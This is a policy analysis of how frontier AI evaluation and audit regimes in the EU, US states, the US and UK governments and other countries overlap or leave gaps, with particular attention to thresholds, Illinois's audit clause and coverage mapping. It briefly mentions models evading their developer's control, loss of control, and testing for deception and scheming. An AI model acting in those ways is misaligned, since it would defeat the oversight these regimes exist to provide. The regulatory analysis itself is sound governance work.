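# Gaps and Overlap Among Frontier AI Evaluation and Audit Regimes

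## What evaluation and audit regimes are, and how they leave gaps or repeat work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models, and outsiders examine them under several regimes at once. A regime is a set of rules or agreements that determines who tests or audits which models, how, and with what consequence. Some regimes are laws passed by the European Union and some US states. Others are voluntary agreements under which government institutes in the US and the UK test models, or contracts between developers and private evaluators. A regime's remit is the developers, models, risks and stages it is supposed to cover. No single body drew up all these remits together, so some models and risks are examined several times and others not at all.

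### Models, tests and audits

A law needs a definition of "frontier" that developers can apply to themselves, and US state laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define frontier models as those no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They argue that capability bears more directly on risk than compute does. The two definitions can cover different models, because a developer that learns to train with less compute can reach frontier performance without exceeding 10^26 operations, and a model that exceeds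 the threshold still counts under the compute definition after it falls more than a year behind.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute described the main methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Its staff ran automated question sets and gave models multi-step tasks, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. Domain experts probed models by hand, and some studies compared people who had AI help with people who had only existing tools such as internet search. The lightest tests took a few days and the deepest several weeks. The institute thought at the time that the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe, and it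 called an evaluation a snapshot.

An audit is an independent check of whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. It looks at the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues give the reason: harm can come from a model that the company never releases, or from a thief who copies one, and no test of a public product would reveal either problem. So an auditor may need governance records, staff interviews and details of how the company trains its models. Take cyberattacks. An evaluator tries to find out whether the model can break into a network. An auditor tries to find out whether the company ran the cyber test its own policy promised, and whether the people who approved the release saw the result. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model or of the organisation behind it, so on their usage an audit includes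 evaluation.)

A transparency rule requires developers to publish information but doesn't itself add a check on it. Under the Illinois Senate text, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and must state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. As worded, the clause would let a developer report that none did. The rule produces a fixed public claim that outsiders can compare with other companies' claims and an auditor can check. Brundage and colleagues also point out that many of the important details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more would be of limited help.

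Illinois combines disclosure with auditing in an act its governor signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act goes further than the earlier California and New York laws by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. In the Senate text, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following the safety framework it wrote for itself. The developer also defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in that framework, so it seems a company with lax thresholds could pass. A clean audit report is weak evidence about what the model can do unless someone competent has also tested the model.

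### Why one model falls under several regimes

Evaluators can test an AI model remotely, whereas a chemical plant inspector has to visit the plant. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the developer can run identical copies in any data centre and offer access through an online interface. An evaluator in London can therefore test a Californian model from their office, provided the developer grants them an account with the right permissions.

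Rules can also differ from place to place while the model's weights stay the same. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposing views of how far one regime's demands spread. One is that AI compliance is divisible, so a developer can give European customers full EU-grade documentation and supply the minimum elsewhere at low cost, because it has already paid for the expensive part, building the model. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so tailoring them to each market would cost too much and the EU's version becomes the global baseline. On either view, several authorities end up with questions about the same weights.

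A law may apply to a frontier model because of where the model is sold, used or developed, even if the developer is based elsewhere. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, while California's has no express territorial limit and may reach beyond the state. The Illinois Senate text bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement. A large company that trains a model in California and sells online access to customers in Paris, New York and Chicago could therefore come under four laws with one release.

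Voluntary testing requires access but no legal authority. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for CEPA, a policy research centre, reported in mid-2026 that the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that it published its evaluation within a week. The institute cannot impose decisions on companies. She also warned that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping regimes if every government develops its own standards. The mechanism she describes is real, though a Google fellow might be expected to worry about it.

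### Gaps, overlap, duplication and redundancy

A coverage gap is a model, risk or stage that no regime examines in practice, even if a rule covers it on paper. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that eleven had at least one provision in each of four areas, from risk assessment to incident reporting. Yet outside the EU none of them imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. A coverage gap differs from the "evaluation gap" in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which concerns tests that are run but fail to predict how models behave in the real world.

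For the opposite problem, the most careful vocabulary comes from the US Government Accountability Office, the body that audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines three conditions:

- Fragmentation: more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service.
- Overlap: agencies or programmes have similar goals, similar activities or similar beneficiaries.
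- Duplication: two or more agencies do the same thing, or provide the same service, for the same beneficiaries.

GAO treats these as points on a continuum and does not label any of them good or bad. Whether a given overlap helps or hurts has to be assessed separately.

Adapted to AI, overlap means that two or more regimes cover the same model, the same risk and the same stage, such as testing before release. *The Dimensions of Allocations of Authority*, a book chapter on how governments divide regulatory power, explains that two bodies overlap only as far as both their subject matter and their function coincide. A regulator that audits a company's biosecurity procedures and an institute that tests its model's biological knowledge share a subject but have different functions. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's AI Office and the UK institute as having overlapping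 mandates and sharing various functions, which comes closer to full overlap.

GAO's definition of duplication needs a bigger change. It depends on whether the activity is the same, but repeating a test can be worthwhile, as it is in any experimental science. For evaluations and audits, duplication is better defined as overlap in which the second check adds cost but little or no information. Redundancy is overlap that someone keeps on purpose because the second check may catch what the first missed. How often it does so depends largely on whether the two checks have the same blind spots. Under GAO's guide, analysts should similarly find out whether overlap between existing programmes was intentional and whether the reason for it still holds.

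How much overlap an analyst finds also depends on what the analyst counts. GAO's guide compares two federal reviews of science and mathematics education. GAO's own 2012 review found 209 programmes in 13 agencies. A year later, a White House committee used a different definition of "programme" and found 252 programmes in 11 agencies. Whether a model faces six regimes or ten similarly depends on what the analyst counts as one regime.

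GAO's work on consumer product safety, which eight federal agencies oversaw in 2014, suggests that adding regimes doesn't always shrink the gaps. The road-safety and consumer-product regulators both covered certain infant carriers that parents can also use in cars, and agencies reported that mixing expertise made oversight more comprehensive. But it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the consumer-product regulator should handle some recreational boating equipment. The two dealt with each other informally and seldom, and GAO warned that unsafe products might go unregulated. The legal scholar Buzbee explains such gaps by arguing that when many regulators could take up a problem, but none has a jurisdiction that matches its causes and effects, each has an incentive to leave it alone. He calls this the regulatory commons.

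AI offers a little evidence on this. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) checked 480 AI incidents against several governance frameworks and flagged 47 (9.8%) as non-compliant under two or more. For each pair of frameworks, between 2.2% and 11.3% of the incidents flagged under at least one were flagged under both. The study concludes that having several frameworks does not provide a safety net by default. I think this supports only a modest claim, because low overlap is to be expected if the frameworks address different duties, and a sample of incidents cannot show how many harms the frameworks prevented.

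### Contiguity

Contiguity here means that two remits meet without leaving anything uncovered between them, like fields that share a fence. This is a working definition, because the word does not appear to have an established use in writing on regulation. Remits with a gap between them are like fields separated by a strip of land that belongs to neither owner. Both owners may tend their own fields well and never look at the strip.

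The Illinois Senate text leaves a gap in reporting before a model is released, and closes it only for large developers. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the text defines as making the model available to a third party. If staff use a model inside the company for six months before release, that duty does not cover those months. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A developer with $400 million in revenue does not have to, even if its model is above the compute threshold. Where the summaries are required, they cover the developer's own assessment, which may not draw on any outside test.

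### Two senses of complementarity

Calling regimes complementary can mean two different things. In the first sense, testers examine different things and their results can be combined. Granados Hernández gives three examples. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can replicate autonomously. Apollo Research in London concentrates on deception and scheming, and government institutes can draw on national security information that companies lack. The AI Security Institute said it chose its test areas partly to avoid duplicating work elsewhere.

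This division of labour fails when nobody covers a risk because each specialist assumes another does. It can also fail when every specialist does their part but they test different versions of the model, so their results don't all describe the same system. And if only one group tests for deception and makes a mistake, no other group is in a position to notice.

In the second sense, one authority is a backstop for another. The standard example is *Rome Statute Art. 17*, part of the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The court must turn away a case that a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the accused, as well as unjustified delay or a lack of independence or impartiality that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to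 justice. A state counts as unable only if its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed or is unavailable. The court also turns away cases that are not grave enough. An ICC document quotes the court's chief prosecutor as saying in 2003 that having no trials before the court would be a major success if this was because national institutions were doing their work.

A backstop authority fails if it doesn't step in when it should. This would usually happen because the first authority only appears to do its job, which is why most of Article 17 is about distinguishing genuine proceedings from sham ones. An AI regime that defers to another's audit would need similar criteria, covering for instance an auditor who depends on the developer or a test that comes too late to affect the release. The criteria can also be too narrow. A rule modelled closely on the court's test of inability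 might leave an evaluation office with no biologists in charge of biological risk, because the office functions normally and has not collapsed.

The comparison does not hold for timing, because the court deals with crimes after they happen. If a backstop evaluator waits for the first evaluator to fail, the model may already be in use, or the backstop evaluator's staff may have lost the access and practice they need to step in.

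### The questions for a designer

Anyone building or judging a set of regimes faces the following questions. Their order matters because a designer who cuts repeated tests before looking for gaps and checking access may cut the only test that works.

1. Which regimes apply to which developers, and with what force?
2. Which models, risks and stages does no regime cover?
3. Can the testers get the access that their remit calls for?
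4. Which repeated tests are worth their cost?
5. What does one evaluator have to record and share before another can use the result?
6. When should a regime accept another's evaluation or audit in place of its own?
7. Who should test what on a single model, and when?
8. Which bodies can coordinate all this, and with what powers?
9. How much of the answer rests on evidence, and how much on analogy with other industries?

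## Which regimes apply to frontier developers at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two binding laws on frontier models in force in the EU and the US in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois audit requirement takes effect a year later. The American and British governments also test models before release, but only those that developers agree to share. For now, the EU's AI Office is the only body in the table below that can demand access to a model and fine a company for refusing, and none of these regimes requires an audit yet.

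| Regime | Binding on | Threshold | What gets checked, and by whom | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties, or designation | The developer evaluates its own model; the AI Office may also evaluate it | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
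| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign it | As in the Act | The developer and, with exceptions, independent outside evaluators test each new model | August 2025 | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | The developer assesses its own models and discloses any outside role | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
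| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | As in New York |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Nobody; companies opt in | Not applicable | The federal government gets up to 30 days of early access and uses classified cyber benchmarks | June 2026 | None |
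| CAISI testing agreements | Nobody by law; five companies have agreements | Not applicable | CAISI, a federal centre, tests capabilities and national security implications | By agreement | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody; companies opt in | Not applicable | The institute tests models that developers share | Since 2023 | None |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It puts general-purpose models in two tiers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, the lower tier begins at 10^23 operations and brings only duties on technical documentation and copyright. In the upper tier, which begins at 10^25, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep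 the model secure. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these rules, can move a smaller model into the upper tier. It can also grant a waiver to a developer above the 10^25 threshold, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

The Act lets developers do the evaluation themselves. The expectation that outsiders take part comes from the Code of Practice, which explains how a developer can comply with the Act's broadly worded duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Companies that sign must bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new model, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or the company cannot find anyone suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic,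 Google and xAI have signed.

Meta declined to sign the Code, but it must still comply with the Act, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same duties. As Kodama and Chen explain, the Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's. The guidelines also warn that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Staying out of the Code therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid outside evaluators.

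Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained from the developer aren't enough to show whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it may demand access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but the panel cannot open an evaluation itself. Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

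Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate particular cases but does not set up routine testing of every release, so a model could go from training to retirement without the AI Office ever testing it. The possibility of an inspection still gives developers a reason to keep their own evaluations in order, even if they are never inspected.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office's powers to enforce them, including by fines, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Lawmakers amended the Act during 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for those amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. On that timetable, the AI Office has had its full powers for four months. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

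### What the three state laws have in common

California, New York and Illinois share the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue line, in nearly the same wording. The laws cover a developer once it begins training a model of that size, and they count its revenue and that of its affiliates from the previous calendar year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025).

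The central duty in all three laws is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" in which the company explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover a fixed list of subjects, including the capability levels that the company treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those levels, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use. The laws do not set the capability levels or prescribe any test, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine. This makes the company's promises legal obligations, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

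"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. The model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
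- by evading the control of its developer or user.

California's list does not include large-scale manipulation, which the EU Code covers, unless the manipulation takes one of the listed forms. A developer that sells in both the EU and California has to assess more kinds of risk under the EU Code than under California law.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the civil penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large developers, so the penalty clauses set no fine for a company with $400 million in revenue.

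New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes the company's approach "in detail", a phrase missing from the California and Illinois lists. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider further reporting and publication requirements. That office could probably require more documents, such as post-incident plans. The clause granting these powers doesn't mention audits or tests, so a rule requiring either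 would be open to challenge.

California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency receive the reports in their states. None of the three laws lets its agency test models. The agencies read what developers send them, and the attorney general can sue. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the law and require them to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners.

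The duties in the New York and Illinois acts apply in addition to duties under other laws. Complying with one state's law does not satisfy another's, though some clauses let a designated federal rule substitute for some or all of a state's requirements. One framework will probably satisfy all three state laws because the required contents are so similar.

An inventory like this is best built from the statutes. CSIS's comparison lists 15 days as the usual deadline for incident reports in Illinois, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours. The comparison also lists January 2027 as the start of SB 53, which had already been in force for months when the comparison was published.

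The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the EU's 3% ceiling is $15 million, fifteen times the ceiling for a first violation in any of the three states. At $50 billion in revenue, the EU ceiling rises to $1.5 billion, while the state ceilings stay the same. State fines can accumulate over several violations, but for the largest developers the publicity of a lawsuit is likely to matter more than the fines.

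### The Illinois audit

The yearly independent audit requirement that sets Illinois apart begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The details below come from the enacted text of Illinois Public Act 104-0538.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks and transparency. An auditor would check that the framework covers every required subject and that the company followed it. That section also covers the reports published with each model, the summaries of internal-use risk sent to the state, and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit covers them only where the company makes commitments about them in its framework. For example, every framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the auditor can check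 whether the company did what it described.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the act bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", which leaves some doubt about whether the developer may also pay its auditor to test its models. It also does not require developers to change auditors periodically or to wait before hiring an auditor's staff.

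Auditors need no licence, but they must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. They must also work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies maintain detailed standards. Frontier AI has no standards as settled as those, so the first auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what a thorough audit involves.

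The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. The company may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and requiring confidentiality. The act refers to "materials" and does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a test would have to argue that this was reasonably necessary to judge compliance.

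The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the explanation for each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given named senior staff real authority over compliance;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
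- the people who carried it out, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages them;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the act doesn't clearly give officials a right to them. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

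If a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the company skips the test for one model, the auditor would report a material deviation and the company's reason for it. The attorney general could then sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If the framework had never promised the test, the auditor would have no deviation to report, even though the model would also be untested. Failing to commission an audit is a separate violation with the same maximum penalty. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The state agency can impose fines itself, but only for missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid fees.

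The first published audit report under Illinois law could come well into 2028 or later, because the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a framework also starts on the same day in 2028 as the duty to hire an auditor, although developers already covered in California will have had frameworks since 2026.

### How California and New York dropped the audit

California considered an audit requirement before Illinois did. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual audits by independent assessors and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists both among the controversial provisions that the 2025 law left out. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025 and supported third-party evaluations.

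In July 2025 SB 53 gained an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, but it was removed by September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the removal first among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes on the list raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others, including the state Chamber of Commerce, wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported it. The legislature then passed it by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

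An early version of New York's RAISE Act (S. 6953-A) required an annual independent audit from the day the law took effect. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and was absent from the signed text. In her signing memorandum, Governor Hochul complained more generally that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity".

The Illinois audit clause seems to derive from that New York draft. Both start the duty 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later than the general start date. Both require the auditor to assess internal controls and the senior staff responsible, and the lead auditor to sign the report. Illinois added rules on financial interests, fees and competence, which the draft lacked. It also softened the clause in several places. The draft would have required auditors to list every instance of noncompliance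 they found, while Illinois has them report material deviations. The draft would also have let New York officials read the report with only the redactions that federal law required, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The New York draft contained two other duties that have no counterpart in Illinois. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, and prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without that prohibition, an auditor can find that a company followed all its procedures and still released a dangerous model.

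Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Governor JB Pritzker defended the law as a response to inaction in Washington, and Capitol News Illinois quotes him as saying that many in the federal government were "captive to special interests". The Illinois vote is evidence against the view that a bill requiring audits cannot pass. California's experience can't settle the question, because the sponsors of its bill dropped the audit requirement while making several other concessions, and nobody knows which concession won over which opponent. Delaying the start of the audit requirement may have helped in Illinois, but California's bill proposed a longer delay and still lost the requirement.

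Supporters of mandatory outside checks begin with the developer's conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". There is also evidence that voluntary practice is inconsistent. CSIS cite the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. This is a strong argument for requiring tests, but it supports the Illinois audit less directly, because the audit would expose missing tests only at companies that had promised them.

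During the drafting of the EU Code, industry argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond what the Act requires. That is a fair reading of the Act's text, but the objection doesn't apply when a legislature writes the duty into a statute, as Illinois did. Opponents also argue that this kind of regulation stifles innovation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes this objection to OpenAI and finds it weaker once SB 53 had lost its audit requirement and applied only to the largest companies. An audit of a few companies with revenue above $500 million is unlikely to cost enough to slow them much unless it delays releases, and the Illinois audit is annual and doesn't hold up releases.

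A more serious difficulty is the shortage of qualified people and agreed standards. The EU Code's drafters acknowledged this by excusing companies that can't find a suitable evaluator. Illinois instead allowed almost 18 months between signature and the start of the duty. If the supply of competent auditors does not grow by then, companies may hire whoever meets the wording of the competence rule, and the public will get clean reports that provide little assurance.

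Commentary on this dispute often fails to distinguish clearly between evaluations and audits. CSIS discusses the Illinois audit under the heading of third-party evaluations, next to the EU Code's outside tests. All three states let the company decide whether to use outside testers, and require it only to describe its approach and disclose the extent of the testers' involvement. No US state law yet requires outside testing of frontier models. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require third-party checks, but it was far from passage in mid-2026.

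### Voluntary testing by the US and UK governments

The US federal government came close to requiring tests in 2026 but did not. In April Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model reported to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe". But the executive order that President Trump issued on June 2 is voluntary. Participating companies give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order provides for classified benchmarks of models' cyberattack capabilities. A public list of such tests would help attackers and let developers train for them, but classification may prevent other regimes from seeing the tests or using the results.

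The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tests models' capabilities and national security implications before public release, under agreements with individual developers. In spring 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover most of the leading American developers, more than any state law's testing requirement does, but a company could withdraw without violating any statute.

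The US government does have compulsory powers over access to models. On June 12, ten days after the voluntary order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive involves no testing, so it isn't an evaluation regime, but this inventory includes it because a similar directive could disrupt the other regimes by cutting off a foreign evaluator in the middle of a test.

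The UK's AI Security Institute is the most exposed to that risk because it has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release. Its influence depends on the quality of its staff and on developers' wish to keep a good relationship with the British government. Developers also contract private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and those arrangements too last only as long as both sides want them.

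### South Korea, Japan, China and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is the closest to the EU and state laws. Article 32 requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations. Companies do the assessments themselves, and the maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

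Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and contains no penalties. Australia's law is still a proposal.

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore cover DeepSeek's and Alibaba's public chatbots, but would not cover a model that either company used only in-house.

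## How to find models, risks and stages that no regime covers

To find gaps, an analyst has to take each combination of model, risk and stage and look for someone who checks it, rather than list what each regime covers, as an inventory of laws does. The results form a coverage map, a table with one cell for each combination.

### Drawing the map

1. List the developers and their models. Include companies below the legal thresholds, foreign companies, models that only a developer's staff use, and firms that modify other companies' models.
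2. List the risks, using research on AI harms and records of past incidents. A list copied from the laws will omit whatever the laws omit.
3. Divide each model's life into training, internal use, release and later modification.
4. Divide what a checker could examine into the model's capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its weights and the company's practice.
5. For each combination, mark a check as required, voluntary or absent, and note whether the developer or an outsider carries it out. Write down the clause or agreement behind the mark.
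6. Add the name and date of the last check that somebody actually made.

Four models, five risks, four stages and four objects of scrutiny make a table of 320 cells. Security and company practice vary little from one risk to another, so an analyst can fill those in once per model and stage, which reduces the total to 192. Starting with one risk and one object, such as capabilities relevant to biological weapons, and adding the others later is easier still.

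Step 6 is needed because a gap can remain in practice even when a rule exists on paper. The EU's AI Office may evaluate a model under Article 92, but the map should show an outside check only after the office has run one. If several regimes apply to the same cell, the analyst should enter the strongest mark and list the others beside it. A "Required" mark also needs a note wherever the developer wrote the requirement, as with the frontier AI frameworks under the state laws, because what is required then depends on what that company promised.

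The entry for a voluntary check by outsiders should note what was disclosed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, which few outsiders get to study. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. That cell should be marked "voluntary, outsider", with a note that readers can't check most of the reasoning.

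### Compute thresholds

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations must meet the EU's strictest duties if its developer sells it there, but it doesn't count as a frontier model in any of the three states. This gap matters because some recent, leading models fall within it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), has given evidence that strong models also fall below the line of 10^26 training operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* discloses that Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure by IT之家. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov notes in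 a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

So the state laws can cover Anthropic as a company while leaving out most of the models it released in 2026. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, one model above 10^26 is enough to bring a developer under the act, but the developer's framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models, meaning those above that threshold. The bill encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. The disclosure statement and yearly audit apply to the whole company, but the auditor checks compliance with duties that mostly concern the larger models.

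According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. He expected the change to bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Keeping the revenue test would spare small companies but leave their models uncovered.

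A threshold of 10^25 operations would also become outdated. Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 let developers get the same result with about a third of the operations. If methods improved that much every year, then in a little over two years a developer could do with 10^25 operations what takes 10^26 today.

Other single measures have their own problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this number. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than its GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but also scored higher on the capability index that Anthropic uses (149 against 137), so a limit on loss would have restricted the weaker model first.

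A better rule would combine a compute threshold with a power to designate smaller models based on capability tests. The EU already has such a power. It works best after release, when anyone can run inexpensive benchmarks on a model. Before release, only the developer knows that a small model is unusually capable, so the rule also needs to require the developer to notify the regulator.

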